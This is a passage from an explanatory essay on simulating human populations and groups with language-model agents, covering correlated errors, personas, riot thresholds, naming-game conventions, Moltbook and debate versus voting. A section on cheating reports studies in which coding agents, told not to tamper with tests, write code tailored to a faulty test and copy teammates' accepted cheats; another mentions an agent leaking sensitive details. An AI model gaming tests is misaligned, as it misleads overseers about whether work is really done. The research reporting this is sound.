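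$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\big]$$

where $Y_i(w_i)$ is the resident's response, which is assumed to depend only on her own leaflet. Once residents talk, her response depends on everyone's leaflets, and the council needs to know

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Y_i(1,1,\dots,1)-Y_i(0,0,\dots,0)\big]$$

which compares a town where everybody gets the leaflet with a town where nobody does. In the example, the first quantity is +10 points and the second is −5.

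Running the experiment inside the town would not show the campaign's overall effect either. Suppose the council posts the leaflet to a random half of the residents, and the nurses' reply still reaches three quarters of both halves. Support ends up at 25% among those who got the leaflet and 22.5% among those who did not. The leaflet appears to have raised support by 2.5 points, although the campaign has lowered support in both halves.

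Interference can reverse an effect, but discussion could also strengthen a good argument, or change nothing because the subject bores people. We can't learn which outcome is usual from the archive of 70 experiments, however accurately a model predicts its results, because the participants didn't discuss anything with each other. In Music Lab, the choices of visitors who decided alone were a poor guide to how popular songs became in any one world.

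To measure the leaflet's effect, including the effect of people talking about it, researchers would have to randomise whole towns, posting it to everyone in some and to no one in others. Each town would then count as roughly one observation, however many people lived there. The 119,330 participants in the Nature archive would fill about 170 worlds of 700 people, the size of Music Lab's. Partly because each group counts as roughly one observation, there is far more data for testing simulations of people who answer alone than for testing simulations of groups.

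## Are a thousand copies of one model a population?

Simulated residents are cheap, so a researcher who doubts her forecast for the hospital march can question 10,000 of them instead of 1,000. With real people, the same increase would cut the margin of error by about two thirds. But when Verasight made its simulated poll ten times larger, the error hardly changed, probably because the extra respondents were more copies of the same model and repeated its mistakes.

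Copies of one model lack a dependence that townspeople have. Residents influence one another and separate instances do not, so nothing in the interviews corresponds to the feedback behind a riot or a hit song. The copies also have a dependence that townspeople mostly lack. They share every weight, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the model's training data contains many news reports of angry crowds outside closing hospitals, and the model overstates every resident's chance of marching. All 1,000 simulated residents are then too keen, and nobody's reluctance cancels the error. (Real people share some errors too, for instance if they all read the same newspaper.)

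The product formula still holds, but the probabilities for all the simulated residents are off by the same unknown amount.

### What a shared error costs

Let $e_i$ be the gap between simulated resident $i$'s answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the true share of yeses in the town. Write it as $e_i=b+u_i$, where $b$ is the part that all the instances have in common on this question and $u_i$ is the rest, which varies independently between instances. Over many questions, $b$ is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of $e_i$, the correlation $\rho$ between two instances' errors is the share of that variance that comes from $b$. Averaging $n$ answers divides the variance of the independent part by $n$ and leaves $b$ as it was, so

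$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent answers would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. Leslie Kish proposed it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). A pollster learns less from twenty households on one street than from twenty scattered across a country.

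If the errors of 1,000 instances have a correlation of only $\rho = 0.05$, the effective sample size is $n_{\text{eff}} = 1000 / (1 + 999 \times 0.05) \approx 20$, so the 1,000 answers carry the information of about 20 independent ones. A hundred instances would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and a million would still be equivalent to about 20, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

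On an evenly divided question, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a shared error of about 11 percentage points. The average error in Verasight's first test of real simulations was even larger, at 14.5 points. A poll of a dozen people picked at random would have a smaller error on average.

Huang and colleagues estimate how many real respondents a model is worth. For questions with known human answers, they build confidence intervals from the first $k$ simulated answers, then find the largest $k$ at which the intervals still contain the human average as often as they should. In their illustration, 40% of people would answer yes, but the model does so 60% of the time. From about 18 simulated answers on, the interval is too narrow to include the human figure. On 385 opinion questions, the best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. On maths questions for school pupils,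 all eight were worth around 20 or fewer. These models are now old, but the method works for any model.

### Majorities that share their mistakes

Shared errors also weaken the best-known argument for trusting a majority, the jury theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. The theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) restates, applies to a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that voters decide independently and that each is right more than half the time. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and 98% of the time in a group of 101. With 1,001 voters, a mistake is almost impossible.

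Suppose the 1,001 voters' errors have a correlation of 0.05. Their majority is right only about 81% of the time, roughly what 20 independent voters would achieve. This assumes that the voters' shared chance of being right varies between questions according to a beta distribution, as in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026). Recruiting more voters doesn't help, because on some questions the shared error pushes everyone's chance of being right below half, and a bigger group is then more likely to be wrong.

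*Unanimously Bullish* compares trading calls made by models from three companies (Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) on the same shares on the same dates. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% expected from independent voters.

### How much the errors overlap

Dependence is strongest when one model answers the same prompt repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), each model rated the same items ten times. The correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Agreement also depends on the task. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna gave test questions to instances of a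 small open model. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, agreement was 0.97 on hard multiple-choice questions and 0.51 on maths problems, where there are many ways to go wrong.

Models from different companies are less alike than copies of one model, but they still share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, against about 94% for independent voters with the same error rates. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs,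 but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. People share errors too, but less. Ten human labels for the same pairs were equivalent to about 5.8 independent ones.

Better models may make simulated populations less varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

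None of these tests used personas, and all of them had right answers, so 0.39 and 0.96 are not suitable values for the formula when simulating a town. In surveys with personas, it is easier to see that sharing a model also makes the simulated people too alike.

### Too few kinds of people

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* compares simulated answers with human ones on 27 questions from the World Values Survey. The simulated answers varied less on every question, and overall they kept about 24% of the human variance, or roughly half the standard deviation. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of digital twins in which the twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes. Newer models do not always give more varied answers. When Park and colleagues simulated people from demographic facts, GPT-4o compressed the spread of answers only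 a little, while the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 compressed it to 0.70 of the human level.

A simulated population has to match the combinations of answers that real respondents give, as well as their answers to each question. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measures how well simulated samples cover these combinations. Under its main settings, every model did worse than a crude program that draws the answer to each question independently of the others.

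Personas restore some variety. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 open-ended questions and measured the range of opinions in their answers. One sentence giving an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in range. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably widen the range further, and narrowed it on three models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, had almost no effect. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), sets of personas that differed more from one another were associated with more varied responses to creative tasks.

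Personas can widen the range of a model's opinions without making it match the range among people. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and compared their answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 people. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely increased the share of the human range they covered. The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them. Personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than six standard deviations, when a difference of two is considered huge among people. Some of the mismatch may come from the personas and not the models, because Xiao and colleagues built the personas from sampled combinations of attributes. But personas also overshot the human range in *The Deliberative Deficit*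 (2026), where they raised the diversity of views in a group from about 7.5 to 27.7 on a measure where human groups score about 19.

The evidence on mixing different models is divided. Of the remedies that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from three developers lowered the correlation. But when Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel's effective votes fell slightly, to 1.9. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, also found no noticeable benefit from mixing models in groups of agents that reviewed code, job applications or scientific papers. The results may differ because Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed small models. Kim and colleagues found that stronger models share more errors, which would leave less to gain from mixing them.

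Fine-tuning can help or hurt, depending on the data. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers, and it closed a median of 69% of the gap on their eight distortions, compared with 53.5% for prompting with the same interviews and surveys. With only demographic facts about each person, the trained model closed 28%. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, training on literary characters hurt. It cut one model's coverage of the human range from 47% to 16%, and the model then gave the middle answer to the personality questions 84% of the time.

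### Why a crowd is more sensitive than an average

Suppose a simulation of Granovetter's crowd gets the average threshold right, at 25, but shrinks the standard deviation from 13 to about 11.3. The smaller figure is 13 multiplied by 0.87, the ratio for Park and colleagues' best-informed simulations. They measured that ratio on survey answers, not thresholds, so it is only an illustration here.

If the researcher asks each simulated person "Would you join if 40 others had?", 91% say yes, compared with a true figure of 88%. For a crowd of ten, 9% say yes, compared with a true figure of 12%. The simulated share is within 3.4 points of the true one for any crowd size she asks about, an error most pollsters would accept.

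But the real crowd riots and the simulated one does not. The real crowd's thresholds have a standard deviation of 13, which is above the critical value of about 12.2, so nearly all 100 people join. In the simulated crowd the standard deviation is 11.3, so only about one person starts and the riot stops at about two. The simulation is missing the few people with very low thresholds, who hardly affect the average but without whom the riot can't begin. If the simulation kept only half the spread, as on the World Values Survey questions, nobody would start.

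An error shared by all the simulated people can have the same effect even when the spread of thresholds is right. If the standard deviation is the correct 13 but every simulated threshold is 1.5 too high, the riot stops at about 5. Asking 1,000 real people for their thresholds would probably reveal the shift, but adding more simulated people would neither reveal nor reduce it.

The mix of personalities also affects how crowds simulated with language models behave. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, simulated small crowds whose members could see and hear one another. Whether an ambiguous alarm set off a panic depended on the personalities in the prompts and on which model ran the agents, because some models responded more to personality than others. Durupinar had no data from human crowds to show which model behaved most like people.

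### Patterns that survive uniform agents

Other group patterns are less fragile. In the small town from the section on agent-based models, all 12 residents followed the same rule, and the town still segregated. Wu and colleagues add the example of flocking, which Craig Reynolds reproduced in 1987 with simulated birds that all followed the same three rules. On this view, a thousand copies of one model might be good enough for many questions.

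Copies of one model seem able to stand in for a population where the differences that start a collective process come from people's circumstances. The residents in Schelling's segregation model don't need different tastes, because chance puts some of them among neighbours unlike themselves, and those residents move first. But if everyone in a square sees the same thing, their circumstances don't differ, and a riot starts only if somebody is unusually willing to act alone.

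Whether the copies can stand in for a population also depends on how precise the answer has to be. Wu and colleagues describe a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses clustered on the same popular numbers as people's (33, 50 and 66), but it chose the numbers in between much less often than people did. A researcher could use these guesses to learn which numbers are popular, but not to estimate how many people would choose 20.

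Wu and colleagues also question what such a simulation adds. When all the agents behave alike, mathematicians can often work out the result directly. In the voter model, for example, each agent copies others by the same rule, and there are formulas for how fast the group reaches agreement. If a pattern still appears when all the agents are alike, the researcher may not need the language model.

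## What changes when language-model agents interact?

A group of agents often behaves differently from a single agent, even when all of them are copies of one model. In several recent experiments, researchers let copies of a model interact and got group results that no copy had produced alone. Most of these researchers were studying the agents as a system in their own right, not trying to imitate people, because companies now run many agents side by side and want to know what the group will do.

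### The naming game

The simplest of these experiments use the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to say the same word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. The game goes like this:

1. The program picks two of the 24 agents at random.
2. It gives each agent the rules, a list of ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, and a record of that agent's last five encounters.
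3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the two letters and the result to both agents' records, deletes any entry older than the last five, and picks another pair.

Agents earn points for matching one partner, not for agreeing as a group, and the prompt doesn't mention that a group exists. Yet with all four models, every agent in a group ended up using the same letter. This happened by about round 15 with three of the models and took longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. The result is a convention, an arbitrary habit that everyone shares, like shaking hands.

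The letter the agents settled on was surprising, but their agreement was not, since even very simple programmed agents reach a convention in this game.

### A preference that no agent showed alone

In the experiments, some letters won much more often than others, although in theory each should win equally often because all letters are equally good. *Individual bias* is what an agent prefers before it interacts with others, and *collective bias* is a group's tendency to settle on some options more often than others after its members interact.

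Individual bias sometimes explains which letter a group settles on. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move. Isolated interviews would have been enough to predict that. But with a list of ten letters that left out A, groups of Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still favoured particular letters, even though individual agents showed no detectable preference on the first move.

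To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first moves, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. After one encounter, an agent almost always repeated its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched if it had not. The choices were still balanced at that point, but by the third encounter they were not, because the model responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped.

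| What the agent remembers | Chance that it plays M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| Played Q and missed, then played M and missed | 55% |
| Played M and missed, then played Q and missed | 85% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q to a partner's M | 94% |
| Matched on M, then played M to a partner's Q | 16% |

If the model treated the letters alike, the chances of playing M after two mirrored histories would add up to 100%, but the two pairs in the table add up to 140% and 110%. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of playing M in the third encounter was 56%. From then on, M turned up in more of the matches, agents stuck with it, and most groups settled on it.

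An isolated interview measures only the top row of this table. Repeating the question would not have shown which letter would win, because the bias toward that letter appears in how the model responds to its history. A conditional interview that described a history would have revealed this bias.

The bias toward one letter also affects how firmly a group holds to its convention. After a group had settled on one letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter. Conventions on the favoured letter were harder to overturn. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started out agreeing on the less favoured letter abandoned it even without any stubborn agents.

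### Preferences amplified, created and reversed

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, then ran the game with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as man and woman. They tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen model QwQ-32B. They ran 1,000 groups of 24 agents for each combination of word pair and model, which was feasible because they had recorded in advance how each model responds to every possible memory.

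In GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups, interaction strengthened some preferences, created others and reversed others. Single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups did so more strongly. Single agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African". Single agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

Programmed agents with a fixed preference can produce only the first of these results, amplification. Agents can create a preference where none existed, or reverse one, only if their responses depend on their history, as in the table for Q and M.

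The models also differed in ways that their first moves didn't reveal. For "her" and "his", all four had nearly the same individual preferences, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". For each pair of words, Llama groups settled on the same word almost every time, while GPT-4o groups of this size only mildly favoured one word.

We can't infer much social meaning from the winning words, because the agents saw them as labels in a game, with no sentence around them. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean only that the group's choice differs from the individual preference, and they make no claim about which word should win.

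### Larger groups leave less to chance

Flint and colleagues mainly studied what happens as the group grows. Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but the chance of a group settling on "African" was 0.599 with 3 agents, 0.720 with 10, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000.

Condorcet's jury theorem describes a similar effect, although its voters decide independently and these agents react to one another. In both cases, a small bias that chance can hide in a small group becomes decisive in a large one.

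The group size at which the result becomes certain varies widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with the words "short" and "tall", but chance still played a part in groups of around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Group size can also change which word a group favours. Llama's individual preference for "straight" reversed only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested five agents before deploying fifty would have expected the wrong word.

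These results differ from those of Music Lab, an experiment in which the same song could do well in one of eight separate worlds and poorly in another. That variation was part of the reason isolated answers predicted a song's success poorly. A large enough group of GPT-4o agents makes the same choice in every run, yet their answers in one-on-one interviews still don't predict it.

### Why the group ends up where it does

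A simplified version of the game, with invented numbers, shows how interaction can create or reverse a preference. Suppose agents remember only their last encounter. After a match they repeat the word. After a miss they choose M with probability 0.6, whichever word they played before. If $m$ is the share of agents saying M in one round, two agents who meet both say M with probability $m^2$ and say different words with probability $2m(1-m)$. The share saying M in the next round is therefore

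$$m' = m^2 + 0.6 \times 2m(1-m) = 1.2m - 0.2m^2$$

If agents choose evenly between M and Q before they have any memory, the share choosing M rises from 50% to 55%, then 60%, and reaches 89% after ten rounds. If they initially prefer Q, so that only 40% choose M, the share still rises to 45%, then 50%, and continues until the group agrees on M.

A small group may never move towards M. With three agents who each choose Q with probability 0.6, there is a 22% chance that all three begin with Q. They then match every time, so none has a reason to change. With 100 agents, the chance of a unanimous start is practically zero, so the group can drift slowly towards M. Flint and colleagues explain the effect of size in roughly this way, with the outcome depending on early luck in small groups and on how the agents respond to each other in large ones.

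Their own equation follows the same logic with a longer memory. An encounter has four possible outcomes, because each of the two agents can say either word. Counting agents that have played fewer than five times, there are 1,365 possible memories. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents whose memory is in state $k$. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

The term $-x_k$ covers agents who leave state $k$ because a new encounter changes their memory, and the double sum covers agents who arrive in it. An agent in state $i$ meets one in state $j$ with probability $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that the meeting leaves the first agent in state $k$. The model's recorded responses determine $P_k(i,j)$. Physicists call this a *mean-field* equation because it treats each agent as meeting the average of the whole population. This treatment is exact only for an infinitely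 large population.

The group stops changing when arrivals balance departures:

$$x_k = \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

This is the same kind of condition as $F(r)=r$ in Granovetter's riot model. The only solutions are nearly always the two in which all agents' memories contain only the same word. But a disturbance can move a group away from a solution. In the simplified game, everyone saying Q is a solution, but if 1% of agents say M by mistake, 1.2% will say it in the next round, and the group drifts away from Q. Agreement on M is stable because mistakes die out.

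For many combinations of model and word pair, agreement on either word is stable. Each word has a *basin of attraction*, the set of population states from which the group will move towards agreement on that word. Every group starts with empty memories, and therefore in the same basin. A very large group always settles on that basin's word, but in a small group, a few chance matches can move the population into the other basin.

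The equation also accounts for the exception of "less" and "more", where large groups of Llama agents never settled on one word. Agreement on either word is unstable, so the group keeps using both.

These results come from a very simplified setting in which any agent can meet any other, every agent in a group runs on the same model, and there are only two words. In a real organisation most agents would deal with only a few others, and Danforth's riot simulations showed how much that can matter. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents also gave short reasons for their choices. Larger groups again had stronger biases, but the researchers say that reversal needs further testing in this version. The models are now old, and newer ones presumably have their own biases.

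### Cheating that spreads

Agents can influence one another even when they aren't rewarded for matching each other. In Durupinar's simulated crowds, alarm spread outwards from the first frightened agents as others saw and heard them, although no rule in the program passed emotion between agents.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied current models on a task closer to real work. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Its instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and report the problem if the task was impossible. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

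In team conditions, agents could open a shared file that showed the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most versions of the file labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
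| In a team, after seeing only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |

This model rarely cheats when tested alone, but in a team where one agent has got away with cheating, nearly all the agents cheat.

Vaid traced the jump from 7% to 33% to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Teammates could not have caused the jump, since the file was still empty. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty file without it. Researchers who put agents into a group usually change the instructions too, and can easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the group.

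The effect of seeing a cheat is much better established, because Vaid also planted cheats in the file and varied one thing at a time. One accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may depend on the task, though. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

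Agents may have copied because they treated the label "accepted" as permission. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The file also gave agents a working method, which they couldn't get from honest teammates because every honest program failed. That would explain why rejection gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

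Most of these experiments are in effect conditional interviews, so a tester who thinks to show a model an accepted cheat can discover that it copies such cheats without running a whole team of agents. But a conditional interview can't directly measure how far a cheat would spread.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 language-model agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

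Copying probably doesn't fully explain that gap. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the file was empty. Agents near a cheater may also have had other things in common, such as an easier problem to cheat on. But cheating did spread, and honest agents could slow it. When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, instead of 30%.

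Timing mattered in teams, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. Testing the honest agent, the cheat or the warning separately could not reveal this difference.

### Seeing others and being influenced by them

All these agents had a reason to pay attention to one another. In the naming game they earned points for it, and in Vaid's teams they needed help from the file to complete their task. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a test of what happens without such reasons. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums, much as people do on Reddit, and humans are supposed only to watch.

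*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed about 185,000 agents on the platform and found many of the statistical patterns of human online communities, for instance in how activity is distributed. But these patterns do not show whether one agent's post changed what another did.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested directly whether interacting changes what agents post. For each comment an agent made, they compared the agent's own posts before and after with the post it had commented on. If commenting had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been more similar to that post than its earlier ones. On average they weren't, and the changes looked the same as for randomly chosen posts that the agent had not commented on. Agents also did not visibly move towards the kind of post that had earned them upvotes. The researchers call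 this "interaction without influence".

Much of the activity hardly counts as conversation. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied 1.3 million posts and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a thread they had started. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocated. The agents do sometimes change their behaviour together, because each one downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and carries it out. When the platform redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step on the list. Like the people in Weber's example who all open umbrellas when it rains, the agents are responding to the same thing rather than to one another.

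Groups can also become more distinctive without any member changing. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 Moltbook forums for 18 weeks. The forums' vocabularies grew further apart, and in some of the smaller, specialised forums the posts became more alike. But long-staying agents did not grow more alike. Newcomers were already closer to the forum they joined than to a randomly chosen one (similarity 0.47 against 0.34, where 1 would mean the same meaning), and agents who fitted in stayed slightly longer. Similarly, the residents of Schelling's town never changed their tastes, but their moves changed the neighbourhoods.

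Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoltNet* that rewards do change agents. They report that 71% of agents wrote posts further from their own profile descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. But agents also drifted away from their descriptions during their first week on the platform, so some of the change would probably have happened without the votes. Li, Li and Zhou checked for this by shuffling the votes at random and found no effect beyond chance, which makes their result more convincing.

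Feng and colleagues' finding on hostility is harder to dismiss. They found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. But some subjects may provoke hostility in both posts and comments. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), which also uses Moltbook data, warns that reply links show association, not causation.

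Moltbook is also a poor example of a society without humans. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured how regularly agents posted, assuming that agents post on a schedule unless humans intervene. By this measure, only 15.3% of the agents looked autonomous, and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Irregular posting could have other causes, so these figures are rough. But security researchers had already found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that people could post as any of them.

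The results from Moltbook and from the laboratory may not conflict as much as they seem to. A language model responds to the text in its prompt. In the naming game, the program puts the last five encounters there, and in Vaid's teams, the agents open a file of their teammates' code just before submitting. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among agents, similarly argues that seeing something in context is enough to influence an agent, whether or not it has absorbed any norm. In an extreme case, an agent gave away sensitive details in 27 of 29 messages after reading posts that made this seem normal.

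Once the text has gone, the influence may go with it. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook agents keep no memory between sessions, which would explain why a comment on Monday leaves no trace in Thursday's posts. (Li, Li and Zhou list them as having memory, so this is not settled.)

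If this explanation is right, a researcher simulating the hospital march can't assume that the residents influence one another just because they share a neighbourhood chat. A resident who reads on Tuesday that her neighbours plan to march will take that into account on Saturday only if her prompt still includes Tuesday's messages or a good summary of them.

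## How can genuine collective behaviour be told from pooled individual behaviour?

Suppose 400 simulated residents join the hospital march after a week in a neighbourhood chat. Perhaps 400 would have gone anyway, or perhaps the instructions for using the chat, rather than the conversations in it, made them keener, as one sentence in the team instructions did to Vaid's coding agents. The basic test is to run the same residents again with the links between them cut, pool what they do, and see whether the town with the chat does anything that the pool doesn't. The Yale brainstorming study made this comparison with people, using real and nominal groups.

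### Cutting the links

The researcher needs to run each version many times, and she should compare the spread of the results as well as their averages. The march that could stop at 50 people or grow to 550 had the same average turnout as one that draws about 300 every time, so comparing only the averages could miss the effect of the chat.

She also has to decide what the isolated residents do while the others talk. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) show why this matters in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They asked eight copies of a Qwen model to divide a $10 million community grant. Half received a private brief with one set of priorities, and half received a brief with another. The copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, they answered a ten-question personality questionnaire unrelated to grants.

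The copies that talked for 30 rounds changed their personality scores by 0.92 points more than idle copies with the same briefs. This is the total across five traits, or about 0.18 points per trait. In a second scenario, about retraining workers, the difference was 0.91. But the copies that talked had also spent those 30 rounds writing about the subject. When Zheng and colleagues had other copies write the same amount alone, their scores changed by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those of the idle copies. About three quarters of the shift therefore occurred without a partner, and the rest was small enough to be chance. These results don't support as large an effect of social interaction as the paper's title implies.

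For the march, a good control would let each resident read messages recorded in a different run of the town. She would read as much as before, but nothing she wrote could change what she later read from her neighbours.

Zheng and colleagues counted each group of eight as one observation, for the same reason that a trial of the council's leaflet would count each town as one. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) criticises open-ended simulations that rely on a single run or a few pooled runs. It compares how often the same patterns of communication recur across repeated simulations with how often they would by chance.

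### Debate against a vote

Researchers have most often compared agents that interact with agents that don't on problem-solving, because it is easy to score. In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then vote. Debating groups usually beat a single agent, but they also make more attempts at the question, so the fair comparison is with a vote among the same number of separate answers.

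Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran this comparison on 23 small open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Three agents debating for three rounds write nine answers, so the control was nine separate answers from the same model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or of correct claims for the biographies.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
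| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Writing biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

The gains of 3 to 7 points between the first two columns on the middle three tasks aren't evidence that conversation helped, because the vote gained as much or more without any conversation. The debates also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because every agent rereads the others' answers in each round. Even when the debates mixed different models, they scored about one point lower on average than a vote among the same models.

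Even a revised answer can look like the result of discussion when it isn't. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave ten copies of a small Qwen model hard maths problems. A single answer was right 25.6% of the time, and the group was right 58.8% of the time after three rounds of debate. The group's vote was right 61.0% of the time when each agent saw only its own previous answer and could revise it, and 63.2% of the time when the agents read solutions to unrelated problems instead. Debate was harmful with a different model, Ministral, whose agents abandoned correct answers 70% of the time after reading their peers' answers.

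Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical reason why debate adds so little. Think of each agent's belief as a bag of ten tickets, six marked with the right answer and four with wrong ones. The agent answers by drawing a ticket and putting it back. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ticket to its bag for each. If all the agents began with the same mix, three of the five answers will be right on average, so the bag will hold 9 right tickets out of 15, which is still 60%. In general, if a bag holds $W$ tickets, a share $p_t$ of them right, and the agent reads $n$ answers, then

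$$E[p_{t+1}]=\frac{Wp_t+np_t}{W+n}=p_t$$

Agents in this model influence one another, and debate may move a particular group towards the right answer or away from it. On average it does neither, so the gain in accuracy comes from the vote.

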